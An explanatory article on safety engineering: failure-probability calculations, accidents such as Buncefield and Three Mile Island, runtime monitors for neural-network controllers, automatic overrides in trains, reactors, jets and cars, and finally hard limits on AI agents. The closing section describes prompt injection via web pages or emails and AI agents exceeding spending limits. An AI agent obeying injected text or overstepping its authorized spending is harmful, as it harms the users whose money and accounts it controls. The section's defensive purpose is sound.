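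The failure rates of the sensor, logic solver and valve add up, because a fault in any of them can disable the function. Equipment makers therefore try to use only a small part of the allowance. The industrial electronics maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists 26 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours for one of its modules, which gives a probability of about 0.0001 that the module fails when needed, if it is tested yearly. The company advises that such a module use no more than a tenth of the SIL 2 allowance.

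A plant can also duplicate the devices, but common-cause failures limit the benefit. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes a term for them, roughly β × λ × T ÷ 2, where β is the fraction of failures the devices share. If β is 10%, this term alone is 0.0007 in the yearly example, so a second set of devices reduces the probability of failure at most tenfold.

These formulas deal with random hardware faults, and a good result alone does not establish a SIL. PR electronics notes that IEC 61511 also sets requirements for the system's architecture and its *systematic capability*, which concerns mistakes in design and use.

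### What proof tests miss

The simple formula assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, warns that engineers often misunderstand or overlook proof test coverage, the share of these faults that a test finds. A technician may check a sensor's electronics but not whether the pipe leading to it is blocked, or may watch a valve move without checking that it shuts tightly.

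Suppose tests at interval T₁ find a share C of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul at interval T₂. The average probability of failure on demand is then

C × λT₁ ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λT₂ ÷ 2

In the example, yearly tests with 90% coverage and an overhaul every ten years give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0063 + 0.0070 = 0.0133. The 10% of faults that the tests miss contribute 0.0070, more than the 90% they detect, and the function drops to SIL 1.

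A test can also leave the function disabled. Suppose technicians forget to reconnect the sensor after 1 test in 100, and nobody finds out until the next test. That adds about 0.01 to the average probability, more than all the hardware faults contribute in the yearly example. More frequent testing would not reduce this figure, because each test is another chance to make the mistake.

### What independence requires

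A safety function gives its full benefit only if it still works after the fault that made the control system fail. Suppose a stuck pressure sensor causes half of the reactor's runaways. If the safety function has its own sensor and yearly tests, the vessel bursts about once in 1,430 years. A safety function that shares the control system's sensor misses every runaway the sensor causes, so the vessel bursts about once in 20 years.

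Separate sensors, logic and valves can still depend on the same power supply, maintenance staff or computer network. The power supply is the easiest to deal with, because the designer can make the shutdown function trip when the power fails. Errors by shared staff and faults in a shared network do not cause a trip in this way, so they can go unnoticed.

### The Buncefield overflow

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot near London. The tank had a gauge that let control room staff see the fuel level, and a separate switch that was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically if the level got too high. Both failed, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards.

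The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The supervisors relied on alarms to control filling, but the tank's three high-level alarms all used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

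The switch had failed because of its test lever. The lever was horizontal in normal use, and a technician raised it to simulate a full tank. The same model could also guard against a low level, and was then tested by lowering the lever. On a switch that guarded against overfilling, as this one did, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay down or fall down after a test.

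The proof tests that were supposed to keep the switch reliable thus gave people a chance to disable it. The formula λ × T ÷ 2 does not account for this kind of failure. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is better than the padlock because nobody has to remember it.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but Motherwell had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The regulators found that the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often inoperable. Managers did not examine the two problems together. In 2004, they kept the tank in use for almost three months after learning that an earlier switch was broken. Another busy tank had run without a switch for at least nine months.

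An unreliable control system also means the protection system has to act more often. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, or about 50 times a year. If 1 in 50 of these failures would cause an overflow without the switch, and a switch in working order fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the tank would overflow about once in 100 years. If the gauge stuck only once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 5,000 years with the same switch.

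The supervisors' screen showed an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. Apart from the high-level switch, they could stop the pipeline only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on a neighbouring site. The regulators repeated a lesson from an earlier refinery explosion in Texas, that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms.

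### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to break into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The malware gave them remote control of the equipment meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they reached the controllers through the plant's office and industrial networks. The US government blamed a Russian state research institute for the attack.

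The attack failed to do its full damage because its software had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of the shutdown then uncovered the intruders. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) identifies the anomaly as a failed check of the controller's code. Designing the controllers to trip on an internal error was sound, but a plant cannot rely on an attack causing such an error.

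A SIL gives little assurance against an attacker. Random faults in the safety function and the control system seldom coincide, but an attacker who controls both can disable the safety function first and then create the danger. The probability of failure on demand is then close to 1, however often technicians test the valve.

The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks. If other computers need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can let the data out without letting commands in. Safety controllers can also have a physical key switch that must be in the programming position before anyone can reprogram them. An attacker on the network cannot turn the switch, but this helps only if staff do not leave it in that position. The FBI recommends auditing the keys and showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position.

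### The Simplex architecture

Closing a valve makes many processes safe, but a moving aircraft or car still needs something to control it. The *Simplex architecture* replaces a suspect controller with a simpler one. *GURU* credits it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

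*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three components. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody has proved that it is safe. A simpler backup, which engineers have verified, can stabilize the system, perhaps less efficiently. A monitor switches to the backup if the high-performance controller's actions could become unsafe, and can switch back once the system is stable. Engineers call this and similar methods *runtime assurance* because the checks happen while the system is running.

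Runtime assurance is particularly useful for a controller that uses a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of testing and verification before deployment can guarantee that such a system will behave only as its designers anticipated. Since a second copy of the network would share its faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours a backup that uses a different algorithm or different sensors.

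The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still rescue the system. The states from which it can do so form the *recoverable region*. Switching after the system has left this region is too late, so the monitor must predict when the system is about to leave.

### When to brake for a wall

Suppose a neural network is driving a small robot towards a wall at speed v, and the backup can only brake, with deceleration b. The braking distance is v² ÷ (2b). At 3 m/s with a deceleration of 3 m/s², this is 1.5 metres.

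A monitor that switched at 1.5 metres would let the robot crash. It checks the distance only at intervals, the brakes take time to engage, and the network may speed the robot up in the meantime. Let a be the robot's greatest possible acceleration, and τ the monitoring interval plus the brake delay. At each check, the monitor can let the network continue only if the distance to the wall is greater than

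vτ + aτ² ÷ 2 + (v + aτ)² ÷ 2b

The first two terms are the distance the robot may travel before the brakes engage, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it may have reached by then. The table uses an acceleration of 2 m/s², a check every 0.1 seconds and a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, so τ is 0.2 seconds. On the slippery floor, the brakes are half as effective. Distances are in metres.

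| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance alone | Switching distance | Switching distance on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.57 | 4.49 |

A robot travelling at 3 m/s could hit the wall at about 2.5 m/s under the 1.5-metre rule, but under the 2.57-metre rule it stops in time on a dry floor, whatever the network commands. The monitor needs a reliable limit on how fast the network can make the robot accelerate, but no information about how the network works. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about the brakes. If the floor is slippery and the monitor still uses 2.57 metres, the robot can hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

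A designer could always assume a slippery floor, but a backup would then take over from the network 4.5 metres from every wall, even on dry concrete. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this trade-off by calculating the recoverable region for current conditions and choosing among several backups. They report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults and protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitating examples.

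The backup also must be more dependable than a plant's safety function, because the robot may need it far more often. If a network drives close to the limit ten times an hour and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, it will fail about 88 times in a year of continuous driving. Green and Bell note that engineers normally rate such frequently used functions by dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

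### Tests with a rover, a pendulum and a fighter jet

Nesti and colleagues tried Simplex with neural networks on two machines, one of which was a pendulum that had to balance upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index that equalled 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers estimated the backup could recover. It switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. In one run, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall after a push, and the backup brought it back into balance.

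This monitor checked the pendulum's present state but did not predict the next one. The researchers acknowledged this gap and relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable region. The gap is easier to accept here than for the robot and the wall because the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, but the guarantee is still incomplete.

The other machine was a wheeled rover, which a network steered along a 20-metre corridor. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

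| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall at about 3 m/s, the rover's top speed, with a fixed command in place of the network's | The backup slowed the rover and stopped it before the wall |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the rover | The backup triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Double the network's speed commands from 1 to 2 m/s, to imitate a cyberattack | The backup limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course |

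These were demonstration runs, so they give no failure rate. The researchers kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They reasoned that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but a designer should size the zones for the worst command that could reach the motors.

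The network and the safety software ran on one chip, in separate sections that could exchange only certain data. Only the safety side could drive the motors, and it had no internet connection. This separation protects against a bug or an intruder on the network's side, but a failed chip would disable both sides. Both also used the same lidar, so a false distance reading would affect the network and its backup.

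The US Air Force has used independent limits on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software has flown. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently, but according to Edwards Air Force Base they did not need to.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer method, tested on the same aircraft, that gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly. It passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. Because the commands came from people, the flights did not test the method against a learned controller.

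### Standards for AI under supervision

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the American standards organization ASTM, sets out runtime assurance for aviation, mainly drones. ASTM lists this edition as active. The standard calls the unverified part the *complex function*, which may use machine learning, and the backup the *recovery function*. It also requires an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor and the recovery function use it.

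The protective parts must meet the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the complex function need not. A manufacturer can therefore improve a neural network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The standard also permits a person to serve as the recovery function, but the designer must then account for how long people take to respond.

Under the standard, the system counts as protected only in conditions where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can handle it. If the monitor detects 95% of dangerous situations and the recovery function can handle 90%, the aircraft is protected in 85 to 90% of them, depending on how much their gaps overlap.

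Guidance for other industries is less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI used inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The third is the easiest to justify because the safety case does not rest on the AI. The certification company Nemko notes that the document is guidance, not a set of binding requirements.

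A follow-up with requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 covers the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

### Dangers that cannot be measured or reversed

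A protection system compares a measurement with a limit, so it can act only on a danger that it can measure. A lidar that detects a brick wall may miss a glass door, and a pressure trip does nothing about a reactor that produces a toxic by-product at normal pressure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that work on runtime assurance has concentrated on physical dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. A car could avoid both and still follow an instruction that takes it into a restricted area or leaves it unable to complete its route. The paper proposes checking for these problems too, which is possible because someone can mark the restricted area on a map and calculate what the route requires.

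The backup also needs a state from which it can recover. Suppose the heat from a chemical reaction doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature. At 80°C, the reaction produces 100 kilowatts and full cooling can remove 150. Cooling capacity rises by only 2.5 kilowatts per degree.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat that full cooling removes |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 100 kW | 150 kW |
| 85°C | 141 kW | 162.5 kW |
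| 90°C | 200 kW | 175 kW |

At about 87.5°C, the reaction produces heat as fast as full cooling can remove it. A protection system that turns on full cooling at 85°C can bring the temperature down if the cooling starts quickly enough. One that turns it on at 90°C may work perfectly and still fail to control the reactor, which by then needs a different remedy, such as a chemical that stops the reaction.

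Some actions leave a system in a state from which no backup controller can recover it. A crane's protection system, for example, has to check that the load is on the ground before it lets the hook open, because a dropped load can't be brought back.

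## When automation should overrule the person

A crane that keeps its hook shut while the load is in the air overrules its operator. Train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and a few systems in cars and fighter jets also overrule people, usually in one direction only. For example, a train driver can always brake harder than the computer requires, but not more gently. A reactor operator can start a shutdown at any time but cannot stop one halfway.

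### A train's braking curve

A fast train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead, so a driver who misses a signal may see the danger too late to stop. A train protection computer measures the train's speed and receives the distance to the next stopping point by radio or from beacons on the track. It uses both to calculate whether the train can still stop in time.

As with the robot approaching a wall, the stopping distance depends on the speed v, the time t that the brakes take to build up, and the deceleration b that they can reliably produce. It is

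vt + v² ÷ 2b

Suppose a train is travelling at 144 km/h, or 40 m/s, down a 1% slope. Its brakes would slow it at 0.8 m/s² on level track, but gravity reduces this by about 0.1, to 0.7 m/s². If the brakes take 3 seconds to build up, the train covers 120 metres before they take effect and another 1,143 metres while slowing down, a total of 1,263 metres.

Solving the same equation for v gives the highest speed at which the computer can let the train continue when it is d metres from the stopping point:

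v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

| Distance to the stopping point (metres) | Highest speed before the computer must brake (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 1,263 | 144 |
| 800 | 113 |
| 400 | 78 |
| 200 | 53 |
| 100 | 36 |

These points form the braking curve. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates several such curves, one inside another. The driver sees a permitted speed and gets a warning if the train goes slightly above it. If the train reaches the intervention curve, the system takes control of the brakes. A driver who brakes normally stays below all of the curves.

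An older British system sounded a horn at caution and stop signals and braked only if the driver failed to press a button. Drivers on busy lines pressed it many times a day, and a driver could press it out of habit and continue past a red signal. With a braking curve, the computer keeps checking the speed after the driver acknowledges a warning, and it brakes if the train is going too fast.

The braking curve depends on the assumed deceleration. If wet leaves reduce the actual deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 1,720 metres to stop and overshoots by 457 metres. Assuming a lower deceleration prevents this, but trains then have to run further apart even on dry rails.

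### Chatsworth and Santiago de Compostela

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The NTSB found that the Metrolink driver had been sending text messages, the last of them less than half a minute before the impact. It also found that the lack of an automatic system that would have stopped the train contributed to the collision.

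Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks, requiring *positive train control* on main lines that carry regular passenger trains or the most toxic gases. The system has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch set the wrong way. Congress extended the original deadline of the end of 2015, and the railroads finished at the end of 2020, twelve years after the collision. The system does not stop a train for a car stuck on a level crossing, because it receives no information that the car is there.

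On 24 July 2013, an express train approaching Santiago de Compostela, Spain, entered a curve with an 80 km/h limit at about 179 km/h and derailed, killing about 80 people. Sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed, so it was about five times what it would have been at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to a colleague on the train and braked only seconds before the curve.

ETCS did not supervise speed on that stretch. The older system there, ASFA, acted at trackside beacons near signals, and no beacon enforced the limit on the curve. A train slowing from 200 to 80 km/h on level track, with the brakes in the example above, has to start about 1.8 kilometres before the curve, a distance it covers in 32 seconds at 200 km/h. Braking in time therefore depended on the driver remembering where he was. The infrastructure manager later added beacons to enforce the speed reduction.

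### Reactor scram

A scram rapidly shuts down a nuclear reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. The protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in within a few seconds. Typical triggers are excessive neutron levels, abnormal coolant pressure, low coolant flow, and low water in the steam generators.

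American nuclear regulations incorporate IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems. Under it, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, whether a person or the automation started it. Only a deliberate action by an operator can then return the system to normal.

Without such a rule, a protective action could end too early because its initial effect brought the reading back within the limit. Suppose a reactor trips at 110% power, and power falls to 90% when the rods are halfway in. A protection system that acted only while the reading was above the limit could stop the rods there, even though the cause of the surge might still be present. The rule also prevents an operator from stopping the rods because the first readings look reassuring.

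Operators can reset the system only after the rods have had time to go in. They first have to find out why the reactor tripped, and in American plants a formal review comes before any restart. The reset does not lift the rods, and restarting is a separate step, as it is with an emergency stop button.

Operators keep a manual way to start a scram in case the automation fails. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods did not open on an automatic signal, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

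After a scram stops the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat, initially at about 6 to 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 2,770 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 180 megawatts, which can melt the core if it isn't cooled.

### Three Mile Island

The emergency shutdown worked correctly at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, after the main feedwater pumps stopped. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

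About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water. Within a few minutes, the operators cut the flow sharply. Their gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had learned in training never to let it fill completely. In fact, water was boiling in the core and pushing the level up as it escaped through the valve. The operators did not isolate the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

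It is harder to let automation run to completion for cooling than for a scram. A scram ends when the control rods reach the bottom, but water injection has no such end point, so someone eventually has to turn off the pumps. After the accident, American plants installed displays showing how far the coolant was below its boiling point. Under new procedures, operators could still reduce the flow or stop the pumps, but only when that margin was adequate.

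The accident also began with a disabled safeguard. Two valves that should have been open were closed, which blocked the backup feedwater supply to the steam generators. The operators discovered this after eight minutes.

### What the bypasses at Chernobyl did

Before the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, operators preparing an electrical test disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked several automatic trips, including one that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. The Soviet account that summer put most of the blame on the operators' breaches of procedure.

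INSAG, an international group of nuclear safety advisers, revised this view in 1992, giving less weight to the blocked protections and more to the reactor's design. Most of the control rods had graphite sections below the absorbing part. Nearly all the rods were withdrawn that night, so pressing the scram button first pushed graphite into the lower core, which raised the power there. The rods also took almost 20 seconds to go in fully.

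Bypassing protections was still dangerous, but forbidding it would not have been enough to make the Chernobyl scram safe. A rule that a protective action must run to completion assumes that the action reduces the danger from every state the plant can reach, which was not true at Chernobyl.

### Permits, time limits and displays for bypasses

Plants sometimes need to bypass a safety function. For example, a trip that shuts a reactor down at low steam pressure would keep the reactor from starting, because the pressure starts low. IEEE 603 allows such an *operating bypass* only under suitable plant conditions. If those conditions end, the safety system must automatically remove the bypass, restore the conditions or start the protective action.

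Technicians also bypass equipment to test or repair it. IEEE 603 requires a continuous indication in the control room while part of a safety system is bypassed in this way. The plant's operating licence limits how long the bypass may last, and if the work takes longer, the operators generally have to shut the reactor down. Chemical plants similarly use a permit signed by someone other than the technician, an expiry time, and a substitute precaution, such as a person watching a gauge beside an isolation valve.

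The time limit on a bypass matters a great deal. The reactor shut-off function described earlier is unavailable about 0.7% of the time if technicians test it yearly. Bypassing it for 24 hours a year adds about 0.3 percentage points, but forgetting a bypass for 30 days adds 8.2 points, making the function nearly 13 times as likely to be unavailable as with no bypass.

How technicians take a channel out of service also affects when the system trips. If a system trips when two of three channels signal danger, ignoring one means that both of the others must signal it, so the system misses more dangers. Technicians can instead set the channel to signal danger until they finish the repair. Either of the other two can then trip the plant alone, which raises the risk of needless shutdowns.

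### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Fighter pilots can faint in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s, and to recover it rolls for one second, then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g. In a 30-degree dive, it loses about 100 metres during the roll and 137 during the pull-up. In a 60-degree dive, it loses about 173 metres during the roll and 510 during the pull-up. Waiting two more seconds for a pilot to respond would lose another 200 metres in the shallow dive and 346 in the steep one.

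Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery until a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so. Starting much earlier would be safer in theory, but pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

The pilot can still override the automatic pull-up with a switch on the stick. Keeping the override adds little risk, because an unconscious pilot won't press the switch. A disoriented pilot might press it, but without it an alert pilot couldn't cancel a mistaken pull-up.

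The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Deciding afterwards whether a pilot would have crashed without it takes some judgement, but a few cases are very clear. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover.

### Pedal error and UN Regulation 175

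Brake priority cannot help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, but some cars have a system that limits acceleration towards an obstacle. Japan proposed a common rule for such systems in 2022. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reported that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, and that British crash data linked seven out of eight such errors to automatic cars.

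Japan presented a proposal on acceleration control for pedal error to a UN working party, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022). Germany's expert argued that these systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. The carmakers' association OICA replied that regulators had so far not accepted this for simpler systems, such as automatic emergency braking. France asked about false positives.

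The result was Regulation 175. It took effect on 23 June 2025 and had 59 parties, including Japan and the European Union but not the United States, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*. It originally covered passenger cars without a clutch pedal.

In the basic test, the car stands still with an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres ahead, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it avoids the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going with no obstacle there. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) gives these figures in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026).

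Which of the two speed limits is stricter depends on the car. This table assumes constant acceleration from rest.

| Acceleration | Distance to obstacle | Impact speed without the system | Highest speed that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1.0 m | 8.8 km/h | 6.2 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 10.8 km/h | 7.6 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 1.0 m | 12.5 km/h | 8.0 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 1.5 m | 15.3 km/h | 8.0 km/h |

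The slower car covers 1.5 metres in one second, which is too little time for most drivers to realize they are pressing the wrong pedal. A 30% cut in speed roughly halves the energy of the impact. But the test does not require the car to stop, so a car can pass and still knock a pedestrian over.

An amendment that took effect in January 2026 added pedestrians to the test obstacles, which had been vehicles and walls. It also extended the rule to light goods vehicles and added a test that starts with the car creeping, the slow roll of an automatic when the driver releases the brake, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026). In the creeping test, the car must avoid the obstacle or start suppressing acceleration by the moment of impact.

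A driver overrides the function mainly by switching it off. The regulation sets conditions for switching it off, requires the car to display that it is off, and governs when it comes back on. The driver can also still brake and steer during an intervention. Honda's *Unintended Acceleration Mitigation* describes a system that limits the car to creep speed, so the driver can still move it slowly, and uses a sound and a display to signal that she should release the accelerator.

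Japan will require the original version on new models from September 2028 and on imports a year later. Its stricter version applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea's requirement starts with passenger cars in January 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

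### Work on a global version in 2026

Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States asked for authority to develop a separate global regulation, which could also serve countries outside the 59. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under Regulation 175, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). Some cars on sale already had similar systems that used ultrasonic sensors, cameras or radar, but manufacturers defined the systems' performance differently.

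The group does not yet have good data on how people press the wrong pedal. GlobalAutoRegs reported that South Korean researchers were analysing crash recorders from only nine cases in which the manufacturer had found no defect. The recorders took ten readings a second. A separate Korean study of normal pedal use would show how often it resembles a pedal error, but that study will not have results in 2026.

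In July, Canada told the group that it still had to define false-positive tests, which try to provoke an intervention the driver doesn't want (GlobalAutoRegs summary). In September, members discussed unwanted activation at intersections and railway crossings and reported on vehicle tests by Germany, Japan, Canada, Britain and South Korea (GlobalAutoRegs).

A railway crossing is a hard case because the barrier looks like an obstacle, yet a driver trapped on the tracks should drive through it. A car accelerating at 3 m/s² covers 10 metres in 2.6 seconds, while one creeping at 6 km/h takes 6 seconds. The November agenda was to consider research outcomes and possible conclusions, with a further meeting planned in Japan for January 2027.

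### When the machine should prevail

Suppose the person can always start the protective action herself, and the designer has to decide whether the machine may also start it against her wishes. Let r be the chance that the danger is real when the machine acts, f the chance that she would fail to deal with it in time, and e the chance that the action works. D is the harm from a danger nobody stops, and S the harm from a needless intervention. The machine should prevail if

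r × f × e × D > (1 − r) × S

This is generous to the person, since it assumes that she would correctly ignore every false alarm.

For a train, a needless stop might do 1 unit of harm and a collision 100,000. If the driver would miss one real danger in ten and the brakes work 95% of the time, the left side is 9,500 × r, so the machine should prevail even if only about 1 intervention in 9,500 is necessary. But if a needless intervention does 20,000 units of harm because it could crash an aircraft, about 68% of interventions have to be necessary. These numbers are invented, but no plausible change to them would close the gap between the two thresholds.

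A designer can look for conditions that affect each term. Sensors that can measure the hazard directly, such as a train's speed, raise r. When there is little time to respond, f is high because even a competent person responds too late. If the machine can reach a safe state from wherever it starts, e is higher. If a spurious trip causes only a delay or the loss of a day's production, S is low.

Auto GCAS is the least obvious case, because an aircraft has no safe state in flight. Climbing away from the ground is close enough to one for a few seconds, by which time the pilot may have recovered. The system makes r very high by waiting until almost the last moment to intervene, and the pilot's switch limits S.

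### If the sensor is wrong

The strongest reason to leave the person in charge is that she may know the machine is acting on a false reading. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its data units sent brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight computers, which are designed to prevent a stall even against the pilot's commands, pitched the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back, but the aircraft did not respond immediately. The dive injured more than 100 people, many of them not wearing seat belts.

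MCAS was a similar case. In both aircraft, a false reading triggered a dangerous automatic action, and the pilots knew something was wrong before they could stop it. Since sensors can fail together, having three of them does not by itself justify giving a machine final authority. If a false reading would make the machine do something the person cannot survive or undo, the person needs an override that works immediately.

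A false reading that stops a train usually does far less harm. But a train on fire is safer outside a tunnel than in it, and some railways let the driver delay a stop requested by a passenger until the train has left the tunnel. False trips also do indirect harm, because staff who have seen many of them are tempted to disable the system.

For these systems, a slow procedure for disabling the automation is usually better than an instant override. A train driver whose protection equipment has failed can isolate it after contacting the control centre, and then generally has to run at a lower speed. The lower speed reduces the hazard while the protection is off, and the control centre knows about the failure.

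Regulators can also make manufacturers look for bad readings in advance. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, the American rule on automatic emergency braking includes two tests for false activation and requires a warning when a problem such as dirt on a sensor degrades the system too far. The global group on pedal error has not yet settled its own false-activation tests, and should do so before any country lets the car overrule a driver on a railway crossing.

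## Spending caps, rate limits and permissions for AI agents

AI agents also have actuators, such as the payment card used by an agent that books travel or the database password used by one that maintains a website. Whoever deploys an agent can cap its authority much as an engineer caps a motor's, by limiting the size of each action, how often the agent can act, and the combined size of its actions. Permissions matter just as much, because they determine which accounts and data the agent can reach.

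### Why the limits belong outside the model

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to write "never spend more than $200" in its instructions. An AI model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing forces it to. It may misread a price or lose track of the limit during a long task. An attacker can also use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model then follows as if they came from the user.

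A model that keeps to its spending limit in 99.9% of purchases will still exceed it about 10 times in 10,000, with no bound on the amount. An attacker can do more damage by searching for wording that makes the model exceed its limit nearly every time. A payment company's software can reject any payment above $200 by comparing two numbers, so no wording on a web page can change the result.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so the protocol treats every AI model and agent, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker.

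A limit written into an agent's instructions is inside the system it restricts, as the 2.5-degree limit on MCAS apparently was. The agent's limit is weaker still, because an attacker can add text to what the model reads. The limit has to be outside the agent's instructions and out of reach of its tools. A $200 cap does little if the agent can log in to the bank's website and raise it.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

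AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. Merchants, credential providers and payment processors may use AI models to communicate, but they must run their checks in deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input.

| Role | Task | Can an AI model perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and assembles the order | Yes, the protocol expects this |
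| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is authorizing and obtains her consent | No |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token | Partly, but not the checks |
| Merchant | Sets the price and completes the order | Partly, but not the checks |
| Merchant's payment processor | Takes the payment | Partly, but not the checks |

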